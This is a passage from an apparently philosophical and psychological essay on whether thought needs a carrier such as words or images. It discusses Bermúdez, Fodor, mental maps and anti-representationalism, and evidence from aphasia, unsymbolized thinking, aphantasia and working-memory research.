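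*Bermúdez’s view on inner speech* (Bernués and Jorba, 2025) reconstructs Bermúdez's reasoning. Someone who asks whether her evidence supports a belief has to hold both in mind consciously, so she needs a carrier of which she is conscious. The carrier must also display the logical structure of the thoughts, or she could not see how one bears on the other. Bermúdez maintains that only natural-language sentences meet both conditions. Fodor's inner code has the right structure but is not conscious, while pictures can be conscious but lack that structure. The natural-language sentences usually come as inner speech, although Bermúdez also allows spoken, written and visualized ones.

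Like Lohmar, Bermúdez holds that a thinker needs a carrier that she can bring to mind, but the two differ over which kinds of thinking need words. For Bermúdez, a chimpanzee may keep track of a banana, expect to lose it and choose between fighting and giving way, but it cannot ask whether a rival's rank is good evidence that the rival will take the banana. In the chapter *The Limits of Thinking Without Words*, he adds that wordless creatures can attribute goals and perceptions to others, but not beliefs. The chimpanzee can expect the rival to grab the banana because he sees it and wants it, but not because he wrongly believes that nobody else has noticed it. Lohmar partly agrees, since he thinks scenes are poorly suited to representing other people's false beliefs. Bermúdez also denies that wordless creatures have desires about their own desires, so a chimpanzee could not wish that it were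 less greedy.

Bernués and Jorba think experiments refute the claim that people need inner speech to evaluate their thoughts. Gardier and Geurten (2024) gave a memory test to children aged two and a half to four and a half. After each answer, the children showed how sure they were by pointing to a picture of a confident or a doubtful character, and they could ask for a hint if they thought they had made a mistake. Psychologists usually think inner speech begins at six or seven, so these children were probably judging their answers without it. But they already knew enough language to follow the instructions, and they could have talked to themselves aloud. The result is therefore a bigger problem for the claim about inner speech than for the view that reflection needs some kind of sentence.

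Evans and Brooks (1981) asked adults to judge whether a conclusion followed from its premises. One group had to repeat a counting sequence aloud during the task, which makes silent rehearsal difficult. This group did no worse and answered faster. Bernués and Jorba call this more conclusive than the work with children. But the experimenters stated the problems in sentences about triangles and their colours, and Bermúdez accepts written sentences as carriers. If the participants could still see the premises, they did not need to repeat them silently. A better test would present the evidence in pictures and then remove it.

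Bernués and Jorba also describe a woman who sees a light on in her flat at an hour when her partner is usually teaching. She remembers a newspaper front page about a city holiday, recalls that schools close early on such days, and concludes that her partner is home. None of this has to occur in inner speech. The example is a convincing case of inference, but Bermúdez can accept it because the woman draws a conclusion without asking whether it follows. On his view, she would need words only if she began to wonder whether the newspaper was last year's.

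Their other objection is that the theory makes inner speech either superfluous or unlike what it really is. The driver may mutter only "brakes!" to herself, which does not reveal the structure of her thought that her brakes are faulty and so she should not drive. If she can examine that thought anyway, she did not need a sentence to show her its structure. If she cannot, then much inner speech is useless for reflection, although people commonly mutter such fragments while they reflect.

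Lohmar devotes the last chapter of *Denken ohne Sprache* to Bermúdez's book. The feelings of certainty in Lohmar's own theory suggest one reply. Someone who feels confident about working harder, but not about winning the lottery, can treat one plan as more reliable without describing either in words. But he cannot learn from the feeling why the lottery is a bad plan. If a friend offered him a tip about the winning numbers, he would need to know the reason for his doubt to decide whether the tip removed it. Feelings may therefore be enough for trusting or distrusting a thought, but finding its weak premise requires something with more structure.

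### Fodor's inner code

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor argued that we have good reason to believe in a mental language because the best psychological theories of his day assumed one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the words of this language, called Mentalese, combine into sentences whose meaning depends on the words and how they are put together. To believe that whales are mammals is to have a mental sentence with that meaning in the right role, which philosophers often call being in one's "belief box". The same sentence in the "desire box" would be a wish that whales were mammals.

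Reasoning is then a causal process in which some mental sentences bring about others. Someone who has the sentences "whales are mammals" and "Moby Dick is a whale" in her belief box may come to have "Moby Dick is a mammal" there too. Because the symbol for whales occurs in both premises, a mechanism that responds only to the shapes of symbols, and not to their meanings, can produce the right conclusion, much as a calculator does when it adds. Fodor's theory is best at explaining inference. It also explains weighing well when the options have a logical form, as with the driver's "either ... or" about taking the train or cancelling. It is less helpful in explaining how much she would mind cancelling.

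The inner code could handle retaining by containing a name for a particular banana. The thinker could reuse the name without confusing that banana with its neighbour, even if the two looked exactly alike. But something must tie the name to one banana and not the other, presumably the thinker's past contact with that banana. The inner code therefore needs the same appeal to causal history that Lohmar's pictures seemed to require.

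Fodor keeps the carrier but drops the condition that the thinker can produce it at any time. Each occurrence of a Mentalese symbol is an event in the nervous system, and nobody can produce one at will, as one can say "brakes". The driver may have had a sentence about her brakes in her belief box throughout her phone calls, and it may have led her to take the train without any word or picture coming to mind. Lohmar's third step fails to exclude this possibility.

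Dropping the condition makes it harder to know when a carrier is present. In a review of Fodor's book, Daniel Dennett reported that the designer of a chess program said of a rival program, "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The description was useful because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. But no part of the rival program contained anything with that meaning, and the tendency resulted from how the rest of the program worked. Defenders of the inner code reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that a system must represent what it reasons about but need not represent the rules it follows. The program represented positions on the board, and its preference for early queen moves was built into how it processed them. The reply is fair, but it means that a description can predict a system's moves well without revealing its carriers.

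The inner code does not have to be the only medium. Fodor himself suggested that mental images exist alongside it and interact with it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Mandelbaum and colleagues (2022) among many others who posit several formats. If so, Lohmar could be right about daydreams but wrong to think that conscious symbols carry all thinking.

### Maps in the head

A mental map also has structure, though it differs from a sentence's. Moving the symbol for a tree to the other side of the river changes the meaning of the whole map in a predictable way. David Armstrong proposed that beliefs are relations to such maps, as did David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Elisabeth Camp among the philosophers who find it unclear whether maps contain predicates, while others, including Roberto Casati and Achille Varzi, argue that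 they do. In the sentence "the banana is by the river", one part refers to the banana and another gives its location. On a map, a single mark in a single place does both, so it is hard to say which part is the predicate.

Maps do some things well that Lohmar's scenes do badly. Two identical bananas look the same in a picture, but a map distinguishes them by location until somebody moves one. Maps also make some inferences unnecessary. If the rival crosses the clearing, a thinker who moves one mark on her map updates the rival's distance from every banana, whereas a thinker using sentences would have to work out each distance separately. To weigh two routes, the map user can trace both on the same map and see which one keeps her further from the rival.

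It is hard to map a thought that doesn't specify where things are. If the thinker knows only that the rival is behind one of two trees, a mark behind both would show two rivals. She could use two maps, one for each possibility, but then she needs something other than the maps to represent that exactly one of them is right. A map also doesn't show why she should keep away from the rival. A mapmaker can add a symbol for danger, but that symbol would get its meaning from a convention, as words do.

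Maps also vary in whether the thinker can produce them. A person can draw a rough plan of her kitchen or imagine walking through it, and either the drawing or the imagined walk would be a carrier in Lohmar's sense. But a map would not be a carrier if it were a pattern in her brain that guided her to the kettle in the dark without her picturing anything.

### Do absent things call for representations?

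Fodor, Camp and Lohmar all assume that something bears the content of a thought. In the early 1990s, critics gained a reason to question this when some simple robots behaved sensibly without an inner model of their surroundings. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio replied in 1994 that such successes would not extend to what they called "representation-hungry" problems. Degenaar and Myin quote their definition in *Representation-hunger reconsidered*. Some of these problems involve things that are absent, do not exist or are merely possible. Others involve abstract properties whose instances have little in common physically. Coins, paintings and cows, for example, can all be valuable.

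Clark and Toribio reason that a robot can steer around a rock by responding to light from it, but no light arrives from a rock it will meet tomorrow. If the robot prepares for tomorrow's rock, something inside it must stand in for the rock. Inputs that share an abstract property can differ widely, so the system has to bring them to a common inner state before it can treat them alike. This comes close to Lohmar's argument from the fading of an insight, except that the stand-in may be unconscious and the thinker need not be able to produce it at will.

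Degenaar and Myin argue that an object's absence is no extra reason to posit representations. They do not try to prove that there are no representations. In their example, a woman has to walk around a sideboard in her hallway. One day someone removes it, but she is distracted, or the lights are off, and she walks the same curve as before. If she did not need a representation of the sideboard when it was there, she does not need one now because it is gone.

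The hallway example is good but limited, because the woman acts from habit and would follow the same curve no matter why the sideboard was missing. The driver takes the train because of a fact she discovered an hour ago. Her behaviour depends on what the absent state of affairs is, which is what Clark and Toribio wanted to explain.

Degenaar and Myin therefore turn to mental imagery, which is usually of absent things. On one theory, seeing is a skill of exploring things with the eyes and body, and imagining is a partial, mostly hidden exercise of the same skill. In support, they cite findings that people imagining something make some of the eye movements they would make when looking at it, and that random eye movements disrupt imagery. If seeing a banana involves no inner representation, imagining a banana need not either. Husserl similarly rejected inner images, although he was describing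 experience, not the mechanism behind it.

Even if this is right, it explains weighing less well than retaining. Someone who imagines yesterday's banana can repeat what she did when she saw it. Lohmar's thinker has to combine the banana with a rival's rank and a punishment that has not happened, then change his own part and run the scene again. Degenaar and Myin acknowledge that imagery, unlike perception, may be creative and under a person's control, and that someone might argue from this that it needs representations. They set that argument aside because it would not rest on absence. But control is essential to Lohmar's account, and his case would be stronger if he explained why control over imagined scenes requires symbols, rather than relying on the fact that the insight has passed. On the other side, Van Rooij, Bongers and Haselager (2002) made a start on this problem with a model of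 imagined action that uses no representations.

Degenaar and Myin treat the abstract in the same way. A person can move a small piece of iron by pushing it, blowing on it or using a magnet. These causes have the same effect, but the iron's movement does not represent any of them. Likewise, a brain state does not represent value merely because many kinds of valuable object cause it. They accept that one might argue from the state's wider role instead, and this seems the right approach. If changing the state led to orderly changes in what the thinker inferred about price, theft and insurance, the state would have a role that the iron's movement lacks. A sceptic could still ask why that role amounts to content, and there is no quick answer without an agreed theory of representation.

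At the end of their paper, Degenaar and Myin suggest that even sophisticated thinking might involve only public symbols. A child who learns arithmetic with written digits may later be able to calculate without digits on paper or representations in her head, because she has acquired a skill. They present this as a coherent possibility but do not work it out. The child's brain must have changed, since she could not calculate before, but a change in the brain can be a trace without being a symbol. The hard part would be to explain how she can correctly answer a sum she has never seen if nothing in her keeps track of the numbers.

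### What the accounts predict

The table applies the accounts to three kinds of thinker, and some entries extend what the philosophers wrote. The person without imagery cannot form mental pictures but may have inner speech. The machine produces no text or images between receiving a problem and giving its answer, though the problem and answer may be in words. For Davidson, it may matter whether a person never had a language or has lost one, because someone who has lost it has already learned the difference between belief and fact. He also left open whether a computer could be rational. The last row gives the view that Degenaar and Myin defend as possible but do not claim to have proved.

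| Account | Thinker without a public language | Thinker without imagery | Machine with only hidden activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A symbol one can produce (Lohmar) | Can retain, infer and weigh in gestures or imagined scenes, but struggles with abstract ideas and false beliefs | Can do all three in words or gestures | Does not think, unless activating a hidden state counts as producing a symbol |
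| Public sentences (Davidson, Bermúdez) | Davidson: has no thoughts. Bermúdez: can do all three, but cannot examine its own thoughts | No loss for either, as long as sentences are available | Davidson: thinks only if it can interpret others. Bermúdez: may reason, but cannot consciously examine its reasoning |
| An inner code (Fodor) | Can do all three if the code is intact | Can do all three if the code is intact | Can do all three if its hidden states combine like sentences and cause its answers |
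| No medium (Degenaar and Myin) | Can deal with absent things, but may lack skills that people learn through public symbols | Can deal with absent things through other skills | May succeed at all three, but success alone does not show that hidden states have content |

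## People who have lost language

Aphasia is a loss of language through brain damage, most often from a stroke. People with global aphasia have severe trouble speaking, understanding, naming and repeating. People with agrammatic aphasia keep many single words but lose much of the grammar that connects them. They speak haltingly and leave out verbs, endings and small words like "the". *Grammatical Parallelism in Aphasia* reports that some studies in the 1970s cast doubt on the earlier assumption that these patients still understood grammar. Someone with agrammatic aphasia may know the words "diver" and "dolphin" but be unable to tell from "The diver splashed the dolphin" who splashed whom.

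People with aphasia provide better evidence about thinking than introspection does. MIT's *What is language for?* quotes the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko, who thinks that intuitions and confusions have persuaded people that language is the medium of thought. The driver who mutters "the brakes are gone" cannot tell by introspection whether the words led to her decision or accompanied it. When aphasia takes away someone's language, researchers can test whether that person can still reason.

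A stroke can damage neighbouring regions as well as those used for language, so a patient who reasons badly afterwards may have lost a region that does the reasoning. But whatever the stroke destroyed cannot have been necessary for reasoning if the patient still reasons well. One clear case of good reasoning can therefore be stronger evidence than many cases of poor reasoning, provided the patient has really lost language.

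### Calculating without grammar

In *Agrammatic but numerate* (2005), Varley, Klessinger and colleagues tested three men with large left-hemisphere lesions. Science News' *Math minus Grammar* reports that the men had trouble speaking and understanding language but still had a firm grasp of mathematics. They could carry out complex operations with Arabic numerals. Arithmetic is a good comparison with language because it has something like a grammar. Anyone who subtracts has to distinguish 12 − 5 from 5 − 12, just as a listener has to distinguish "the diver splashed the dolphin" from "the dolphin splashed the diver."

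Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal reported in 2000 that a man with severe agrammatism could reason about causes and about other people's beliefs. When shown a familiar container with something unexpected inside, he understood that a newcomer would expect the usual contents. Bermúdez thinks creatures without language cannot attribute beliefs in this way, but this case may not contradict him, because the man had learned language long before he lost its grammar. The evidence on causal reasoning is less consistent. In another study, two people with aphasia had to arrange pictures to tell a story, and one did badly, possibly because of poor eyesight.

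Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed recent results in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language*. They tested two men, S.A., aged 78, and G.S., aged 50, who scored at or near chance on several tests of grammar. In one task, the men saw a short list of digits turn into another, for example "6 8" into "8 6 8", and had to work out the rule and apply it to new lists. S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40, and neither differed significantly from 40 healthy people of similar age. In a second task, the men chose the missing piece of a geometric pattern and got 25 and 26 of 30 items right, about two standard deviations above the average for their ages.

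The men did not attempt syllogisms, because syllogisms are made of sentences. The evidence that they could still reason deductively therefore rests on the geometric patterns, which also require guessing a rule.

### What the language areas do during reasoning

Brain imaging lets researchers study people whose language is intact. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, review studies in which researchers first locate each participant's language areas, for example by comparing brain activity while the person reads sentences and nonsense words. These areas respond to speech, writing and signing, and to both grammar and word meaning. When the researchers then test other tasks, the same areas show little activity while people do mathematics, follow computer code or think about what somebody else believes. Many demanding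 tasks instead activate a separate group of frontal and parietal areas, the multiple demand network.

Kean and colleagues used this method with 29 healthy adults, 17 to 23 of whom did each reasoning task. Discovering a rule for the digit lists activated the language areas slightly more than applying a known rule did. This effect was reliable, but reading sentences produced an effect more than four times as large. Neither hard geometric patterns nor hard syllogisms activated the language areas significantly more than easy ones did. The multiple demand network responded to the digit lists and the patterns but not to the difficulty of the syllogisms, which instead affected activity in other frontal and parietal areas.

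The syllogism result is less decisive than it looks. The language areas responded strongly to both easy and hard syllogisms, since participants had to read both. Comparing the responses suggests that these areas do not do the extra work of a hard deduction, but it does not show how participants kept the premises in mind. If they used sentences in both cases, subtracting one response from the other would hide it. The geometric patterns avoid this problem because they contain no sentences. Kean and colleagues also acknowledge that their method could miss a brief use of language.

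Other imaging studies find more involvement of language. In *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought*, Hino, Umejima and colleagues (2025) looked for brain activity common to illustrated reasoning puzzles and stories in Japanese Sign Language, and argue that linguistic factors are critical to conscious thinking. But an area can be active during a task that people could do without it. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* (2021) describes such a case. To find out whether reasoning needs the language areas, researchers have to disrupt those areas or study people who have damage to them.

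### When reasoning suffers too

Juliana Baldo and her colleagues have studied much larger groups of patients and found that poor language often goes with poor reasoning. *Is Relational Reasoning Dependent on Language?* (Baldo, Bunge and colleagues, 2010) describes a test in which 107 stroke patients pointed to the missing part of a design. Some items required only matching a visual pattern. The 78 patients with aphasia got 90.6% of these right, compared with 97.4% for the other 29. Other items required combining two or more changes, such as a change of shape along the rows and a change of shading down the columns. On these, the patients with aphasia scored 44.1% and the others scored 73.1%.

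The second kind of item was harder for both groups, and the researchers could not match the two kinds for difficulty. Patients who failed these items tended to have damage in left temporal regions important for language. Baldo and colleagues accept that reasoning and language might use separate networks that overlap in those regions.

*Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) describes a test in which 81 patients sorted cards by colour, shape or number. The examiner said only "correct" or "incorrect" and changed the rule without warning. Patients with aphasia completed an average of 2.6 of the six rounds, and the others completed 4.4. The seven patients with the worst comprehension completed one round or none. Five of them had Wernicke's aphasia, in which people speak fluently but make little sense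 and understand very little.

A separate analysis of 60 patients used the test of arranging pictures into a story. Patients with aphasia scored 34.8%, and those without it scored 60.8%. On a test of spotting what was missing from a picture, the scores were 49.0% and 68.5%, a difference that was not significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education and lesion size. They infer that aphasia is associated with trouble in reasoning in particular. But the gap between the groups was 26 points on the first test and nearly 20 on the second, so the contrast between the tests is not very sharp.

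Baldo and colleagues also think that most case studies test the wrong patients. In the team's own research, agrammatic patients often did well, and the team suspects that these patients still have some inner speech. They would rather test someone who can neither understand nor produce meaningful language. This is a good objection to drawing broad conclusions from S.A. and G.S., because their most striking failures were in grammar, and a man who cannot follow a sentence might still say a single word such as "reverse" to himself.

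Kean and colleagues reply that strokes often damage neighbouring areas together, so patients who lose one ability but keep the other are more informative. Baldo's data may include one such patient, who had Wernicke's aphasia and scored 70% on the picture stories. That is above the average for patients without aphasia, although Baldo's team describes the score as moderately impaired. The team claims only that language helps with difficult reasoning, not that it is indispensable.

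Healthy people can also lose the use of inner speech for a few minutes. In a 2005 experiment by Baldo's group, participants did worse at card sorting while repeating "na na na". According to the 2015 review, tapping a rhythm is much less disruptive in experiments of this kind. But Evans and Brooks found no such drop in performance in their counting experiment, perhaps because their participants could read the premises, whereas card sorters have to remember which rule is in force.

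Kean and colleagues object that many such experiments don't compare the verbal distraction with an equally hard nonverbal one. They add that repeating syllables mainly occupies the brain areas that control speech sounds, not those that handle words and grammar. This second point is weaker against Lohmar, because if "na na na" stops a card sorter from saying "colour" to herself, she has lost a carrier, whichever area produces the sound.

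### Learning language first

Everyone in these aphasia studies learned language before the injury. The Psychologist points out that people could therefore still need language to learn mathematics, even if adults can later calculate without it. Davidson could say the same about belief. Kean and colleagues restrict their conclusion to the adult brain.

To test this, we need people who reached adulthood without a language. Baldo and colleagues describe a deaf woman they call Chelsea, who first encountered language at 32, when she received hearing aids. She learned many words but very little grammar. On the design-completion test, she solved every item that required visual matching but only 20% of those that required combining relations. She also did badly at arranging pictures into stories, though she was average or better at copying patterns with blocks and at jigsaw puzzles.

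Chelsea's results suggest that early language matters, but she also missed formal schooling and decades of other people's explanations. Her parents, who had left school after sixth and ninth grade, scored in the normal range, so a short education alone does not explain her scores. The effect of lacking language is harder to separate from the effect of missing what people teach through it. Fedorenko and colleagues point to deaf people who grew up with little or no language and could still learn mathematics and work out chains of causes, although some kinds of reasoning developed late.

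Chelsea had carriers before she had words. She pointed, gestured and mimed to tell her family what she needed. The aphasia patients had other carriers too. Varley's patients used digits, and G.S. drew diagrams of some of the rules he had found. Jill Bolte Taylor, a neuroanatomist who had a stroke, recalled that her inner speech fell silent but she thought in pictures, and that she reasoned less well.

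The best cases are strong evidence that an adult can reason without being able to form or understand the corresponding sentence. They do not show that anyone can reason without a carrier, so they are consistent with both Lohmar's account and Fodor's. Kean and colleagues think a version of Fodor's inner code is perhaps the most promising theory of reasoning with abstract symbols, but they leave open whether people reason with visual and spatial models instead.

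### Retaining, inferring and weighing without sentences

Most of these tests leave the problem in front of the patient, so they provide little evidence about whether he can keep something in mind. Someone completing a geometric pattern, for example, can look at it again. The digit task is more useful because S.A. and G.S. could see the lists on paper but had to remember the rule from one list to the next. Testing on a rule stopped only after four correct answers in a row. They may have remembered the rule as an image of digits changing places, or with a single word.

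Memory for words and numbers is often worse. *Short-term memory and sentence comprehension in Catalan aphasia* gives average scores of 8.81 out of 10 for visual short-term memory and 3.94 out of 7 for repeating digits, from a standard English aphasia test. The scales are not directly comparable, but the figures fit the idea that some patients lose one carrier and keep another. None of these tests shows whether a patient could keep track of one of two identical bananas.

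The evidence is strongest for inferring, because patients who fail at grammar can discover rules and apply them to new numbers. *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* describes a patient with Broca's aphasia, which typically impairs grammar. The patient was very poor at recalling arithmetical facts but excellent at deriving them from others. Someone who has forgotten 6 × 7, for example, can work it out by adding 6 to 6 × 6.

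We know least about whether people with severe aphasia can weigh options. Fedorenko and colleagues include planning among the abilities that can survive severe aphasia, but a patient can plan the steps of a puzzle without deciding which outcome he would prefer. A better test would let the patient discover from a map that the bridge on his usual route is closed. The examiner would then take the map away and later ask him to choose between a long detour and staying at home by pointing at pictures. If he chose differently when the map showed a different bridge closed, he would probably be using what he had learned to weigh his options.

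## People who report thinking without words or pictures

Patients with aphasia who reason well may be using other carriers in place of sentences, such as digits, diagrams or mental images. Reports from some healthy people are harder to reconcile with Lohmar's argument. They say that they sometimes think a definite thought with no word, picture or other symbol in mind. If they are right, a thinker can use a content without producing a carrier for it in outer or inner sense.

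### Beeps and interviews

The psychologist Russell Hurlburt collects these reports with a method he calls Descriptive Experience Sampling. Participants carry a beeper that sounds through an earphone at random moments during their day. They jot down what they were experiencing just before each beep, usually for about six beeps a day (Hurlburt and Akhter, 2008, *Unsymbolized thinking*). An interviewer questions them about these moments within 24 hours. *Pristine Inner Experience and Descriptive Experience Sampling* explains that the interviewer begins by asking what, if anything, was in their experience, so "nothing" is an acceptable answer. Participants repeat the procedure on several days because it takes practice. Interviewers often conclude that early reports of inner speech were mistaken, and that people mentioned words because they assumed there must have been some.

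"Unsymbolized thinking" is Hurlburt's term for the experience of an explicit thought without words, images or any other symbols. Abigail was wondering whether her friend Julio would pick her up in his car or his pickup truck. She had no words for Julio or the vehicles in mind and did not picture them. Charlene was planning a statistics lecture and deciding between two sets of data. The census figures were more realistic but might take too long to explain. She was weighing, in Lohmar's sense, two options that were not in front of her.

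Evelyn was watching a commercial for the internet provider NetZero and wondering how much cheaper it was than Cox Cable. During the interview she described this thought in four slightly different ways. People who report inner speech soon become confident about the exact words, so her changing wording supports her claim that the thought had no words. She also looked helpless when the interviewer asked what form the thought took, as though she were describing something she did not believe was possible.

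Heavey and Hurlburt (2008), in *The phenomena of inner experience*, sampled ten moments from each of 30 students. Unsymbolized thinking occurred in 22% of the samples overall, but individual rates ranged from zero for eight students to 80% for at least one. If every student had the same 22% chance of reporting it in each sample, only two or three would be expected to report none. The differences are therefore probably real, although ten samples are too few to show that any of the eight never thinks this way.

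### Faint images and quick guesses

Psychologists had a similar argument a century ago. Researchers in Würzburg believed they had discovered thoughts without images. Edward Titchener and his colleagues at Cornell replied that a trained observer who looked hard enough would always find at least a faint image. More recently, the philosopher William Robinson objected in the same way to Charles Siewert, who had described a complicated thought he had on his way to pay a restaurant bill. Robinson suspects that such thoughts come with a few silent key words and perhaps a vague sketch.

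Hurlburt replies that people at Würzburg and Cornell described much the same experience, and that only the researchers' interpretations differed. He adds that nobody can reliably distinguish an extremely faint image from no image, so his method does not attempt it. This is reasonable for describing what is obvious in experience, but Lohmar could still argue that a faint image carries the thought. He would then have to explain how the image can carry such a specific thought. A faint image of a truck would not by itself make Abigail wonder whether Julio will bring the truck or the car.

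Peter Carruthers, who held in 1996 that conscious thinking is in sentences, made a different objection. A woman called Diane was looking at a box of breakfast cereal when the beeper sounded. She reported wondering wordlessly whether to buy it, considering the price and thinking that it might go to waste because she seldom ate breakfast. Carruthers points out that anyone who knew her habits could have guessed these thoughts. He believes she guessed them too, so quickly that she mistook her guess for an observation.

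Hurlburt and Akhter reply that the same suspicion would apply to reports of inner speech. They add that someone guessing would choose something plausible, whereas many participants find wordless thought hard to believe in. The second point is good, but it does not cover participants who are comfortable with the idea from the start. Participants might also learn over a series of interviews that the researchers consider wordless thought a normal answer. Hurlburt and Akhter acknowledge the risk of leading people and would like to see studies by independent investigators.

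Carruthers's objection does not help Lohmar much. Carruthers accepts that people often have thoughts without words or images and denies only that these thoughts are conscious. If Diane unconsciously took the price and her habits into account, she used those contents without a symbol in inner sense, whatever she later told the interviewer. Lohmar needs a view closer to Titchener's, on which Diane had a carrier but overlooked it.

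Unsymbolized thinking may also have a carrier that nobody could observe by introspection. Agustín Vicente and Fernando Martínez-Manrique suggest that it uses the same processes as inner speech, without the conscious sound and feel of articulation. Gregory (2018), in *The Nature of Unsymbolized Thinking*, finds this explanation attractive but has a question about it. Hurlburt takes no position on hidden symbols, and his reports are equally compatible with sentences in Fodor's inner code.

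The beeper also samples only a moment, so the method provides little evidence about how people retain a thought. Benito, another participant, wondered wordlessly whether two workmen would drop a load of bricks, but he was watching them at the time, and Lohmar's argument concerns what happens once the bricks are out of sight. Abigail and Charlene are better counterexamples because they were thinking of absent things. But either might have put her question into words a minute earlier, and the beep would not have captured that.

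### Remembering without mental pictures

Laboratory tests can show more about retention. Many involve people with aphantasia, who cannot voluntarily form mental images. Someone with aphantasia may know that a cherry is darker than a strawberry without being able to picture either. Some tests measure visual working memory, which holds visual information for a few seconds. Participants typically see some shapes or colours, wait while the screen is blank, and then say whether something has changed.

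Keogh, Wicken and Pearson (2021), in *Visual working memory in aphantasia*, found no difference between people with aphantasia and a comparison group in how much visual, spatial or numerical material they could hold in memory, but the groups reported using different strategies. Their errors may also have differed. People usually remember vertical and horizontal lines more accurately than slanted ones, possibly because they use the brain's visual system to remember them. The participants with aphantasia showed no significant advantage for vertical and horizontal lines, which supports their claim that they were not relying on images.

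Other results are less consistent. In an earlier case study, Jacobs, Schwarzkopf and Silvanto's *Visual working memory performance in aphantasia*, one woman with aphantasia did worse than others only when the task demanded the greatest precision. *Memory without Imagery*, by Knight, Milton and Zeman (2022), used a task intended to prevent other strategies and again found no significant difference between the groups. But *Mental Imagery abilities affect visual working memory performance*, a preprint from 2025, reports clear impairments in two experiments. Participants with aphantasia were worse at remembering coloured squares and words, which are easy to name. They were equally impaired with complex fractals and made-up words, so naming does not seem to have helped them.

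Knight, Milton and Zeman (2026), in *Aphantasia and visual working memory*, found no direct evidence of impairment in people with aphantasia, either in their answers or in how accurately a computer program could classify their patterns of brain activity. Failure to find a difference does not prove there is none, especially when the groups are small. Still, several studies have found that people with aphantasia can often remember visual information for a few seconds, even if some do so less well than others.

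People who report thinking without pictures may be using other carriers. *Unseen strategies* (2025) reports interviews in which people with aphantasia described relying on the meaning of what they had to remember, using a condensed form of inner speech, and recoding information externally. Recoding externally presumably means putting the information into an outward form, such as a note or sketch. The study also supports the view that some people with aphantasia have memory problems.

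Ian Phillips suggests that people with aphantasia have more imagery than the definition of the condition implies. In *Aphantasia reimagined*, he distinguishes imagery of an object's appearance from spatial imagery of where things are and how they are arranged, and argues that many people with aphantasia lack only the first. In *Spared spatial imagery solves the puzzle of aphantasia*, he points out that someone who has to remember the angle of a striped pattern can use a spatial or bodily strategy. For example, she could tilt her hand to the same angle. Her hand would then be a carrier that even Lohmar should accept.

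Knight and colleagues raised the possibility in 2022 that memory might also work through visual representations that people are unaware of. In a study described in PsyPost's *Neuroscientists detect decodable imagery signals in brains of people with aphantasia*, 14 people with aphantasia and 18 with typical imagery tried to visualize simple patterns. The researchers could detect signals of what the people with aphantasia were trying to imagine, although these people reported no images.

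This result separates Lohmar's two conditions for a carrier, that the thinker can produce it at any time and that it appears in outer or inner sense. A person with aphantasia who tries to visualize a pattern apparently produces a specific brain state at will, but it does not appear to her, so it would meet the first condition and fail the second. But the study does not show that she can use this state. To find out, researchers would have to disrupt it and see whether her later answers changed.

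### Thinking with little inner speech

Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) studied people at the other end of Lohmar's list, who seldom hear or speak words in their heads. From 1,037 people who had filled in a questionnaire about their thinking, they recruited 46 with low scores for inner speech and 47 with high scores. One statement on the questionnaire was that the person thinks about problems in the form of a conversation with themselves. Both groups did the same four tasks.

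In the memory task, participants saw five words one after another and typed them in order. When the words were unrelated in sound and spelling, the low group got an average of 3.69 right and the high group 4.19. The low group also did worse with words that sounded alike, such as "bought" and "caught". In the rhyming task, participants saw two pictures and judged whether the objects' names rhymed. With pairs such as "sock" and "clock", the low group was right 84% of the time and the high group 92%. The groups did not differ reliably in speed.

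In the third task, participants alternated between adding three to a number and subtracting three from it. Sometimes a symbol or colour told them which to do, and sometimes they had to remember what they had done last. Without a cue, the low group was 93% accurate and the high group 95%. The difference was not significant, although inner speech might be expected to help, because people often do worse at uncued switching when they have to repeat a sound aloud. In the last task, participants judged whether two silhouettes of cats or dogs were identical. Both groups took longer to tell apart two different cats than a cat and a dog, and more inner speech did not increase this delay.

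Among participants who said they had talked aloud during the tasks, having little inner speech was not a disadvantage in either the memory or the rhyming task. Nedergaard and Lupyan urge caution here because the study had less power to detect this sort of effect, but it fits Lohmar's account well, since he thinks spoken and silent words can serve the same purpose. The switching task may have a similar explanation, because a finger tap can stand for subtraction as well as a word can. In a University of Copenhagen news item (2024), Johanne Nedergaard says that some people tapped with their index finger for one type of task and their middle finger for the other.

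The study does not show that anybody lacks inner speech altogether. Nedergaard and Lupyan proposed the term "anendophasia" for such a lack, but they acknowledge that many people in their low group reported some inner speech. Lind (2025), in *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, concludes that Nedergaard and Lupyan offer no compelling evidence that such people exist. *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example*, a reply to both papers, argues that anendophasia is an experience, not a theoretical construct. If so, careful descriptions of particular moments would be better evidence than questionnaire scores about general habits. Researchers could combine the two approaches by sounding Hurlburt's beeper while people from the low group wait for the next sum.

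### How the brain holds an item for a few seconds

Reports and test scores don't show what happens in the brain while someone waits to respond. For a long time, the standard view was that neurons keep firing. In experiments by Funahashi, Bruce and Goldman-Rakic, published in 1989, a monkey looked at the centre of a screen while a spot flashed briefly at one of eight places around it. After a few seconds, the monkey had to look at where the spot had been. Some neurons in its prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, fired throughout the delay, each most strongly when the spot had been in a particular direction. The firing was often weaker or stopped early when the monkey was about to make a mistake, which suggests that it contributed to the memory.

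Mongillo, Barak and Tsodyks proposed an alternative in *Synaptic Theory of Working Memory* (2008). When a neuron fires, calcium builds up at its end of the synapse, the junction where it signals to another neuron, and for about a second its next signal has a stronger effect. A group of neurons that has just responded to a banana therefore stays more strongly connected for that time, even if it falls silent. A later burst of input unrelated to bananas can set off this group more easily than its neighbours. The brain could keep the memory for longer by reactivating the group every so often, which would take less energy than firing continuously.

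Rose and colleagues tested this idea in 2016. Participants had to remember two items, such as a face and a direction of movement, and a cue showed which one the researchers would ask about first. Brain recordings soon contained no detectable trace of the other item, although participants could still remember it when they needed it later. When the researchers then applied a magnetic pulse to the scalp, that item briefly became detectable again, even though the pulse contained no information about either item. The pulse did not have this effect when participants knew that they would not need the item again.

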